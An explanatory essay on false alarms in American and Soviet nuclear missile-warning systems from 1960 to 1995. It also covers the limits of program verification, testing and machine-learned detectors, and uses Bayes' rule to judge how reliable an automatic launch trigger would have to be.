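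Ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces prepared. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Gulf News cites a report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but his denial is specific and he wrote it within two weeks of the event, so it is probably the better evidence.

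Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something wrong in less than a minute. Both received some sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles from submarines. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle level of conference, which judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's own assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may describe different decisions.

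### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the computer that assembled the messages began to fail and changed some of the zeros to other digits.

Borning describes these as random digits. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, give a more precise account in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The chip replaced zeros with twos, and which command post received the twos, and where in the message, varied at random. That explains most of the counts, such as 2, 200 and 2,020, but not all. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the events minute by minute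 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He notes that one screen showed 9,000 missiles during a six-second alarm on 28 May, and another showed six on 6 June.

The main alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Washington time. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The staff called NORAD, which had detected nothing. Within two minutes of the first reading, the duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews switched off the engines but stayed on board.

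The screen then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had already hit their targets. The officers there could check the last reading especially easily, because the Pentagon had not been hit.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference and ten minutes later raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this step as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous and asks why, if everyone thought the data were wrong, they needed a more serious conference to say so. Calling this kind of conference triggered further precautions, including the takeoff of an airborne command post in Hawaii. Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff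 after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The times in Podvig's chronology put it three minutes before NORAD's formal "no", though well after NORAD had told the others that its sensors had detected nothing.

Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records that the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and Podvig's chronology matches it. Borning says that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, but that figure may cover only the first burst, since NORAD declared all clear about three minutes after that burst began.

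The sensors and the computers that analysed their data had worked correctly throughout. NORAD's own screen received its information by a different route and never showed a false missile. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, and no software checked that outgoing messages matched the analysis. As a result, a command post could receive a warning of 2,020 missiles when NORAD had detected none.

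According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could discover the disagreement between posts only by talking to one another, because no single screen showed it.

The false warning recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement to try to reproduce the fault. Brown told Carter that a software change meant to catch the error had not prevented it. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists a Threat Assessment Conference on that day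 as well. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from the same afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that the alarm stayed below that level, and Brown mentions only a Missile Display Conference.

NORAD inferred that a chip had failed, but it could not reproduce the failure in later tests. It changed the filler messages so that they no longer resembled warnings, and added a screen that showed what NORAD was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before he alerted the crews.

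The June alarm is also the more likely source of a famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the President, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames an exercise tape, so in 2012 the National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979. Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The false counts that night included 200 and 2,020, the second of which is close to Gates's larger number. A later Archive posting also quotes Odom as saying that he monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". Gates may have combined the two alarms.

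### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet warning system gave a false alarm in 1983, but the incident did not become public until the 1990s. When Borning wrote in 1987, he could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever failed as NORAD's had. Much of the public account comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, who described the incident to the journalist David Hoffman for the Washington Post in 1999.

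Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the centre's computer signalled a missile launch from a base in the United States, then four more. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

Soviet engineers had tried to keep the system from mistaking sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile. In a 2002 history of the Soviet system, Podvig describes how they put the satellites into elongated orbits from which the American missile fields appeared at the edge of the Earth. A rising plume would then stand out against black space instead of a bright background of land and cloud. That night, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that reflected light reached the sensor anyway. According to Hoffman, programmers afterwards rewrote the software that should have filtered it out.

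By his own account, Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false, though some retellings have him disobeying orders by keeping it to himself. He also told Hoffman that reports of launches were arriving so quickly that the computer had automatically sent the alert to the General Staff. His superiors would therefore have had both the computer's warning and his opinion of it. He was much less sure than he sounded on the telephone, and later put the chances that the attack was real at about even. There is no public evidence that Soviet missile forces prepared to launch.

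Petrov's best-known reason for doubt was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, although they could not have detected the missiles until later in their flight. Podvig repeats the five-missile argument but warns that the story is "a bit more complicated" than the usual version.

Petrov's argument depended on a belief about how the United States would fight, which could have been wrong. Other things he knew made an attack more plausible. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were extremely tense. Whereas the news from New York had made an attack seem absurd in 1960, an officer who considered the news in 1983 might have been more inclined to believe the computer.

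### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), which calls it a weather rocket, says that on Russian radars it resembled the first phase of an American nuclear attack. The Russians feared that a submarine had fired a single missile to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before the main strike. Petrov had dismissed his alarm because it showed too few missiles, but an officer who took this possibility seriously could not do the same, since such an attack would begin with only one.

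The radar had correctly detected a large rocket climbing fast, but it could not show what the rocket carried or why somebody had launched it. Norway had given Russia that information weeks before, in a notice that never reached the radar crews.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the launch led him to activate the briefcase through which he could authorize a nuclear strike. Most of the evidence for this is his own word, and he was in the middle of an unpopular war in Chechnya, so he may have wanted to look vigilant. Within minutes, the radar showed that the rocket was flying north, away from Russia. The physicist Geoffrey Forden has argued that satellites also helped rule out an attack, because the Russians could see that no missiles were leaving the American silos.

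### How close did the American alarms come to a launch?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought that starting bomber engines was a prudent way to save the aircraft from a possible attack, and that senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before anybody used a weapon. Borning, who was far more worried about computers in warning systems, agreed that the country had been "nowhere near" a launch in 1979 or 1980. He reported that most reviewers thought the same, mainly because people had enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning.

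GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and its officials testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. Officers might then have sent the bombers into the air. Sagan also thought that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

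Most of this is compatible with what Hart and Goldwater concluded. None of the alarms reached the level of conference that includes the President, so it is fair to say no launch was imminent. But a good outcome in peacetime is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Podvig adds that the staff performed less well than the official accounts suggest, since they could see that the sensors showed nothing and still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. They did so again on 6 June, three days after the same screen had misled them.

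The officers in 1979 and 1980 also had an advantage over those in 1960. The false missiles entered the system after the sensors, so anybody who looked at the sensor data could see that something was wrong. At Thule, the alarm came from the sensor itself, so checking its data again would only have shown the same strong echo. The American successes of 1979 and 1980 therefore provide little evidence of how well officers would handle another false alarm that came from the sensors, as the moon's echo did.

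### Gaps in the picture and other failures

Only the alarms of 1960 and 1983 clearly came from events that the designers had not modelled and that produced the same signal as an attack. Those alarms might not have happened if the Thule computer had tracked the moon, or if the Soviet software had allowed for that night's alignment of sun and cloud.

The June 1980 alarms came from a hardware fault. A chip changed zeros to twos in the messages after the analysis was over, so even a perfect model of every object in the sky would not have prevented the alarms. GAO put part of the blame on the software for doing too little to check outgoing warnings, but that flaw also had nothing to do with how the computers represented missiles. The November 1979 alarm is usually classed as an operator error, although NORAD never established exactly what its operators had done.

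The Norwegian rocket is harder to classify, since a research rocket looks like a missile. But both governments knew that such rockets existed, and Norway had sent a notice to prevent this confusion. People lost the notice and then misread a correct radar track, so the incident is better described as human misreading.

The wired detector launches at five bright points, the same number of launches that the Soviet computer reported in 1983. A designer who had heard Petrov's argument might raise the threshold to 100, which would have prevented a launch that night. The higher threshold would not have helped against the 1,400 missiles in the test scenario or the 2,020 produced by the faulty chip, because a simulation or a broken circuit can produce a large number as easily as a small one.

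GAO thought that NORAD could have prevented the failures of November 1979 and June 1980, and that its new procedures should stop them from recurring. But GAO expected that sensors could again produce errors like those behind two other American alarms from the same period, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launch, and in March 1980 a Soviet training missile briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

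## Could proof, testing or training remove such errors?

GAO's auditors had learned from experience that no system covers every exception. Four years later, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) tried to show in *The Limits of Correctness* that none ever could. He wrote the paper for a symposium in Budapest where an international movement of physicians was discussing unintentional nuclear war. The US Defense Department had by then spent many millions of dollars on program verification, which tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. Smith argued that even a proof that the launch-on-warning programs were correct should not reassure people.

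### What does a proof of correctness prove?

Software designers start from a simplified model of the problem, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest. Many traffic lights, for example, detect cars by their metal. Cyclists have trouble with these lights because a bicycle contains too little iron, and Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction because it moved more slowly than the designers had assumed. Better designers could allow for bicycles and tractors, but they would still have to ignore something, since nobody could use a model that kept every detail of the world.

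The designers then use the terms of the model to write a specification, which formally states what the program is supposed to do, and the program itself, which gives the steps for doing it. In Smith's example of a milk company, the specification requires one delivery at each store by the shortest route, and the program lists the turns the driver should make. A proof of correctness shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

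The toy detector is short enough to check in this way. Suppose its specification requires `relay` to end up "closed" if at least five points in the image are above 900, and "open" otherwise. The proof rests on the claim that at every stage `count` equals the number of points above 900 among those processed so far. This is true at the start, when no points have been processed and `count` is 0. It stays true because the program adds 1 exactly when the next point is above 900. At the end, `count` is therefore the number of such points in the whole image, and the last two lines close the relay if that number is at least 5.

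That proves only half of the specification. The other half is false, because no line of the program sets `relay` to "open". If the relay was already closed, it would stay closed even when the image was completely dark. Adding `relay = "open"` as a first line fixes the mistake. Smith thought proofs were useful because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their assumptions, which reveals many bugs.

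With the extra line, the program provably satisfies its specification, but it still launches when sunlight on clouds produces five bright points. A designer might instead try to prove that the relay closes only if an attack is under way. Nothing in the program refers to attacks, so the proof would need the extra premise that an attack is under way whenever five points are above 900. The proof is easy with that premise, but the premise is a claim about rockets, clouds and sunlight, and it is false. Nobody could discover that by comparing the program with its specification.

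Smith drew a diagram with the computer on one side, the world on the other and the model in between. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and specifications relate to a model, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. He wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. If somebody had written a formal specification for the Thule radar in 1960 and proved that the program satisfied it, the specification and the program would probably both have omitted the moon.

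A specification can also fail to say what its author meant, even in arithmetic. Smith imagined a program that splits a number *C* into two factors, with this specification:

Given *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*.

The programmer proves that the program satisfies the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 = 14, and the program returns 1 and the number itself for every input. The programmer rules out 1 as an answer, and the next version may return −1 and −14. If the programmer also rules out negative numbers, a prime such as 13 has no acceptable answer, and no program can satisfy the specification until somebody decides what it should do with primes.

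Physical objects are harder to specify than factors. Someone buying a refrigerator might ask for an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and a limit on electricity use, but would probably not think to require that it not throw things across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. And if the buyer puts a running toaster inside, the refrigerator will violate its specification without being defective. People fill such gaps in a contract with common sense, which, as Smith pointed out, programs lack.

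### The verification debate

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that nobody could prove how a running program would behave. He reasoned that a program running on a machine is a physical process, and that people can know about physical processes only from experience, with the uncertainty this involves. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes the angry letters that followed, some of which called the article irresponsible and dangerous. The faulty chip of June 1980 illustrates Fetzer's point, because a proof about the program that assembled NORAD's messages could not have stopped the chip from turning zeros into twos.

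Several researchers in the field replied that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that if it did matter, physics would be impossible too. Barwise, a mathematical logician, largely agreed. He regarded program verification as applied mathematics, which is only as trustworthy as the model it starts from, but he thought models of computers were unusually good because people had designed the computers.

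Barwise was much less hopeful about proving that a whole system would do its job in the world. Such a proof would need a reliable model of the system's surroundings and its users, and he thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. Engineers normally improve such models after something unexpected happens, but Barwise warned that if the system was critical enough, there might be nobody left to do so.

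Ladkin (1996) replied in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith had overgeneralized. Some programs are only about mathematics, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and their specifications can be exactly right. This includes Smith's own factoring example, because a programmer who thinks about it long enough will get the specification right. To deal with broken hardware, Ladkin suggested that engineers prove that either the result is right or the hardware has failed. Similarly, an engineer can specify what an aircraft will do if its crew follow their instructions, without claiming that they will.

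Ladkin then borrowed an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. If designers had access only to their models, they could not tell whether a model resembled anything. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some access to the world, and might sometimes be able to describe it directly in the specification.

These are good objections to the claim that no system can ever be proved correct, but they barely apply to missile warning. Ladkin listed missile warning among the cases in which nobody can establish exactly that a system does what its users intend. His way of handling hardware is also not useful for sensors. One could prove that either an attack is under way or something else has produced the signal, but this was also true when the moon rose over Norway, so the proof would not help operators tell an attack from a false alarm.

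The designers at Thule had all seen the moon, but they had no procedure for working out which of the countless things they knew about would matter to the radar. Borning describes a similar mistake in the American space programme. The Gemini V capsule splashed down 100 miles from its intended landing point because a programmer had ignored the motion of the Earth around the sun.

Researchers can now verify much larger programs than they could in 1985, which weakens one part of the case against proof. At that time they could verify programs of at most a few hundred lines, while officials expected the software for a national missile defence to need at least ten million. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system, seL4, met their specification. Their proof assumed that the hardware worked, and an operating system's task is much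 more clearly defined than that of a missile-warning centre. Even a longer proof would not show that the specification was the right one.

### Accidents in which every part worked

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks wrong specifications are also the main problem in practice. In her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, which egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Requirements are what designers ask the software to do, before anyone writes a formal specification.

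Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes two accidents in which software worked as designed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and, as was normal, briefly triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. In the other accident, a Navy pilot following a test plan aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software was designed to choose a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one.

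In both cases, every component met its requirements. Engineers who had checked the legs, the software and the missiles separately would have found nothing wrong. The same is largely true of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which responded to a high vane reading as Boeing had designed it to. A few examples are not enough to support "virtually all", and the June 1980 chip did break. But one broken chip could cause false reports of thousands of missiles only because of the format NORAD's designers had chosen for the filler messages.

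Leveson does not conclude that reliable software is impossible. She praises the Space Shuttle's flight software, which had very few errors in flight, and attributes this to careful analysis of what the system had to do. For the NC3 network, she recommends simple designs with as little software as possible. She would prohibit AI there because she thinks engineers cannot establish that it is trustworthy.

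### What can testing reach?

On 28 June 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel studying computers for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons research. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the essays he sent with his resignation.

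In his view, people can rely on so much imperfect software because programmers keep testing and correcting it. The military had flown programmers to ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam had left repair notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. The first realistic test of a missile defence would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anybody could fix a bug. The software would also depend on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked.

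Parnas explained why engineers learn less from a successful test of software than from a successful test of a bridge. If a bridge sags slightly under 10 tonnes and slightly more under 12, engineers can be confident about 11, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the bridge. In software, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The toy detector does nothing when four points are above 900 and a fifth is at exactly 900, but if the fifth becomes one unit brighter, the program launches the missiles. Engineers can easily test both sides of that threshold in a program of a few lines, but a large program has far more such jumps than anyone can find.

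A warning system is easier to test than a missile defence in one respect, because it runs every day, and each day without an attack is a realistic test of whether it avoids false alarms. Borning notes that routine operation soon uncovers problems like the false alarm caused by the moon. But as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated while both countries were on high alert, which is when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Testing them properly under those conditions would require many nuclear crises.

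Unused parts of a system can fail in simple ways. Borning retells a story from the journalist Daniel Ford, who asked the general in charge of combat operations at NORAD to demonstrate the special black telephone to the Pentagon that he would use in a Missile Attack Conference. Nobody had ever convened such a conference. The general picked up the telephone and nothing happened. He explained afterwards that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

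Testing in real use also requires that people can survive the failures it reveals. The false alarm at Thule was a useful test because officers could investigate it and engineers could then correct the system. A detector wired directly to retaliation would have revealed the same flaw by starting a war. Corrections can also introduce new errors, and Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of attempts to fix a program do so. Programmers fixing one problem in the Space Shuttle's software introduced another, which delayed the first launch at the last minute.

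Simulation lets engineers test a warning system without a real attack, but it can leave out conditions they didn't anticipate. For the toy detector, they could write a second program that draws artificial images of missile fields, some with plumes and some without, and run the detector on a million of them. If they never thought of sunlight on clouds, none of the images would contain it. Smith objected that such a simulation tests only whether the program agrees with the model, because engineers build the simulation from the same model. Borning made the same point about tests in general, that designers test for the circumstances they expect.

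Engineers can do better by testing the program on real satellite recordings, which can include conditions nobody anticipated. But the recordings cover only what the satellites have already observed. They contain no nuclear attack, and even years of them might not include an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

### Learning from examples

Designers could let a machine-learning system find its own rule instead of choosing the numbers 900 and 5 themselves. They would show it many images labeled "attack" or "no attack", and a training procedure would adjust the system's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. Because the recordings include many nights with a moon, the system could learn to ignore the moon even if no engineer had thought of it.

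Training such a system is difficult because, as John Wentworth points out in *The Moonrise Problem*, there are no real examples of the start of a nuclear exchange to learn from, except perhaps Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would probably be misleading. A system could learn to recognize a rocket from the many recordings of missile launches. Recognizing whether a launch begins a nuclear war is a different task, and none of the recorded launches did. A system that always answered "no attack" would therefore score 100 percent on all the real data and still be useless.

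Engineers would therefore have to make up the attacks. Wentworth doubts this would work, as he doubts specifications, because the people who invent the examples will leave out important things about the real world, just as the people who specified the radar left out the moon. An invented attack contains only what the engineers believe about how an enemy would strike and how the sensors would respond.

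Mixing invented attacks with real peaceful data creates another problem. Every example labeled "attack" would come from a simulator, so anything that distinguishes the simulator's output from real recordings would also distinguish attacks from peace. If the simulated images had slightly less noise, for example, the system could get a perfect score by detecting low noise and learn nothing about missiles. Such a system would be most confident of an attack when given simulated data, like the simulation that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979.

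### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth agrees with Smith that program verification cannot solve the problem, but he thinks another kind of proof might. He wants a proof that a warning system would very probably keep working in situations nobody had planned for. His essay sketches what such a proof would have to show but does not provide one.

Wentworth starts from image generators, which turn random noise into realistic pictures. He imagines a future system that does the same for many kinds of data together, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper reports of where Khrushchev is. Because such a system has learned which combinations of data are likely, it can also make predictions. A nuclear exchange would change all these kinds of data, so it would help the system to keep track of whether one had begun. Wentworth's central hypothesis is that some variable inside the system would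 do this, although no engineer had put it there or labelled any examples. The variable might be spread across many parts of the system in a way nobody yet knows how to find. Engineers would have to locate it and base the warning on it.

He assumes that the system predicts raw data well even in unfamiliar conditions. Beyond that, he wants mathematicians to establish two properties.

- **The pattern is real and will last.** The system must have found a pattern in the world that any better model would have to preserve wherever it has predicted correctly so far. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gives nearly the same answers as Newton's in the cases where Newton's worked.
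- **Different minds would single out the same variable.** If data falls into clear clusters, many different systems will probably keep a separate record of which cluster each item belongs to, because they need it so often. Wentworth hopes for a proof that this also holds for nuclear exchange, and that it covers human brains as well as machines. There would then be a mathematical reason to think that the variable matches what people mean by the words. He suggests that brain scans might one day confirm the match.

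These properties would help with a problem in the toy detector, where nothing determines whether `count` stands for missiles or only for bright points. But nobody has proved either property for a concept like nuclear exchange, and Wentworth says he is not sure that his list is the right one, or that it works at all.

His assumption about prediction also leaves out much of what went wrong in 1960 and 1983, when systems encountered conditions that were new to them. He defends it by saying that a system without this ability is "probably not that dangerous (yet)". That is plausible for an AI system that would have to outwit people to do harm, but not for one already connected to missiles.

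Even a variable with the right meaning can have the wrong value. A thermometer in direct sunlight still measures temperature, but it misstates the air temperature. A variable might stand for the start of a nuclear exchange and still be wrong on a particular night because a faulty chip had corrupted the data. Wentworth's two properties concern what the variable means. For accuracy, he relies on the assumption that the system predicts well.

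Wentworth concedes that the human concept may stop fitting the world. Suppose a system has learned to tell cars from trucks, and manufacturers then start to sell every kind of vehicle in between. The old labels still work for old vehicles, but the new ones have no right label. A nuclear equivalent might be a non-nuclear missile that destroys an early-warning radar. Officers who knew all the facts might still disagree about whether that was the start of a nuclear exchange. Wentworth expects the system could at least detect that the old pattern no longer held, report an error and call a human.

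Detecting that something is new can be surprisingly hard for a machine. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested the models on photographs of house numbers, which looked nothing like the training images. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of picture they had been trained on. Researchers have since found better methods, but a program that detects unfamiliar situations must itself be tested, and its designers don't know in advance what those situations will be.

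Another proposal is closer to the kind of proof that Smith criticized. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes modeling mathematically how an AI system affects the world, specifying which effects are acceptable, and proving that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. This would improve on the proof for the toy detector, because the specification could cover destroyed cities as well as relays, and because outsiders could check the model for omissions. But the proof would hold only within the model. It might guarantee, for example, that the chance of a false launch was below one in a million per year. If the model left out the moon, the calculation could be correct and a false launch could still be almost certain the first time the moon rose in front of the radar.

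## How reliable would an automatic trigger have to be?

People accept small risks from many machines that nobody can prove safe. An automatic trigger might likewise be acceptable if its false alarms were rare enough. How rare they would have to be depends partly on how often real attacks occur, because the rarer attacks are, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false.

### How many alarms would be real?

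Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one serious false alarm per decade, and a real attack comes once in 10,000 years on average. These numbers are illustrative, and the attack rate is little more than a guess, since no country has ever suffered an attack by nuclear missiles. Over 10,000 years, the system would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about one in a thousand.

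It is tempting to think that the chance is 99 percent. But that is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the officers need to know the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Bayes' rule relates the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

P(attack) is the base rate, meaning how often real attacks occur, whatever the detector reports. P(alarm) covers both real and false alarms. For a single year, the calculation is roughly

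(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.001.

Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly change this result. If false alarms fell to one per century, about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as attacks, at one in 10,000 years. When the moon rose, the Thule radar reportedly indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. With the same base rate, that much confidence would be justified only if false alarms of its kind occurred about once in ten million years, and the station was too new to have a record that could support such an estimate.

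A real attack would probably put hundreds of missiles on the screens, so an officer who sees hundreds should worry more than one who sees a single blip. Bayes' rule still applies, but the calculation for a mass attack warning should include only false alarms that look like a mass attack. These are rarer than false alarms in general, although the American system produced two within seven months, in November 1979 and June 1980.

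### What did NORAD count?

Hart and Goldwater published figures for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. NORAD held 3,703 routine missile display conferences in that time, another 147 to evaluate a possible threat, and four Threat Assessment Conferences. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, the naval thesis that Hayes cites, gives NORAD's figures for seven full years:

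| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

There were 999 conferences on possible threats, and none of those threats was real. The number of these conferences rose every year, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD did not classify the routine conferences as false alarms, and Marsh counts only the six Threat Assessment Conferences as false alarms.

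Six alarms in seven years is far more than the one per decade in the example above. With the same guess about how likely an attack is, only about one such alarm in 8,700 would be real. A machine wired to launch at that level of alarm would have started a nuclear war in 1978.

### When would firing be the better choice?

The probability of attack that justifies firing depends on how bad it would be to fire on a false alarm and how bad it would be not to fire during a real attack. A low probability therefore doesn't by itself settle whether to fire. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying in a burning building could kill them.

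Let *C1* be the loss from firing when there is no attack, and *C2* the loss from holding fire when there is one. Each is measured against what would have happened if the state had made the other choice. If the probability of an attack is *p*, then

- the expected loss from firing is (1 − *p*) × *C1*
- the expected loss from holding fire is *p* × *C2*

Firing is better only if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which is the same as

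*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*).

If firing by mistake and holding fire during an attack are equally bad, the state should fire only when an attack is more likely than not. If firing by mistake is nine times worse, the probability of an attack must exceed 90 percent. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, firing makes sense only if holding fire during an attack would be at least about 1,000 times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

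The toy detector cannot work out this threshold, because *C1* and *C2* depend on what happens to people after the relay closes or stays open, and the program doesn't represent that. A better program might use Bayes' rule to calculate *p* from the light and the base rate, but somebody would still need to supply the threshold. In the toy detector, the designer supplied it by choosing the numbers 900 and 5. If images with five bright points come from an attack one time in a thousand, the designer has in effect decided that *C2* is at least 1,000 times *C1*, perhaps without considering the question.

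A fixed threshold can also become wrong later. Suppose the state moves most of its warheads from silos to submarines that an enemy cannot find. Holding fire is now much less risky, because the state can still retaliate after an attack, so the threshold should rise. A president who understood the change could become more cautious, but the program would still fire at the fifth bright point.

Even people who know all the facts disagree about *C2*. The purpose of threatening retaliation is to deter an attack, and if enemy missiles are really in the air, the threat has already failed. One planner might argue that *C2* is large because a quick counterstrike could destroy missiles the enemy has kept in reserve. Another might say that retaliation would save nobody and kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. On that view, *C2* is zero or even negative, and no probability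 of attack would justify firing.

A strategist could reply that an enemy who expects the state to hold fire is more likely to attack. That is a reason to adopt a policy of retaliation before any attack. People disagree about whether it is still a reason to retaliate once the attack has begun, and a designer who sets the threshold has to take a position on that question.

### How much does a second sensor help?

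Dual phenomenology can greatly reduce false alarms if the infrared and radar sensors fail independently. Suppose, again for illustration, that each gives ten false alarms a year and that each alarm lasts five minutes. A radar alarm overlaps with an infrared alarm if they start less than five minutes apart, so each infrared alarm has a ten-minute window around its start, for a total of 100 minutes a year. Since a year has 525,600 minutes, each radar alarm has about one chance in 5,256 of starting in one of these windows. With ten radar alarms a year, an overlap occurs about once in 500 years.

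Now suppose that 1 percent of the alarms have a cause that sets off both sensors. At ten alarms a year, that is one joint alarm per decade, about 50 times as many as coincidence produces. A research rocket could cause such an alarm, because its engine is hot and its body reflects radar. A simulated attack on the live display could also appear to come from both sensors.

Shared causes of false alarms also weaken a joint alarm as evidence of an attack by just as much. If an attack comes once in 10,000 years, about one joint alarm in 20 would be real if the sensors were fully independent, but shared causes reduce that to about one in a thousand. Engineers could reduce the number of coincidences by making each sensor's false alarms shorter, but this would not prevent joint alarms caused by a rocket that both sensors correctly detect.

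Marsh made a similar calculation from NORAD's figures, treating the six Threat Assessment Conferences as about one false alarm a year. She defined launch on warning as firing without waiting for a second kind of sensor. Under that policy, a single false alarm could lead to an accidental war if the President chose to fire, so the expected wait for such a war might be as short as one year.

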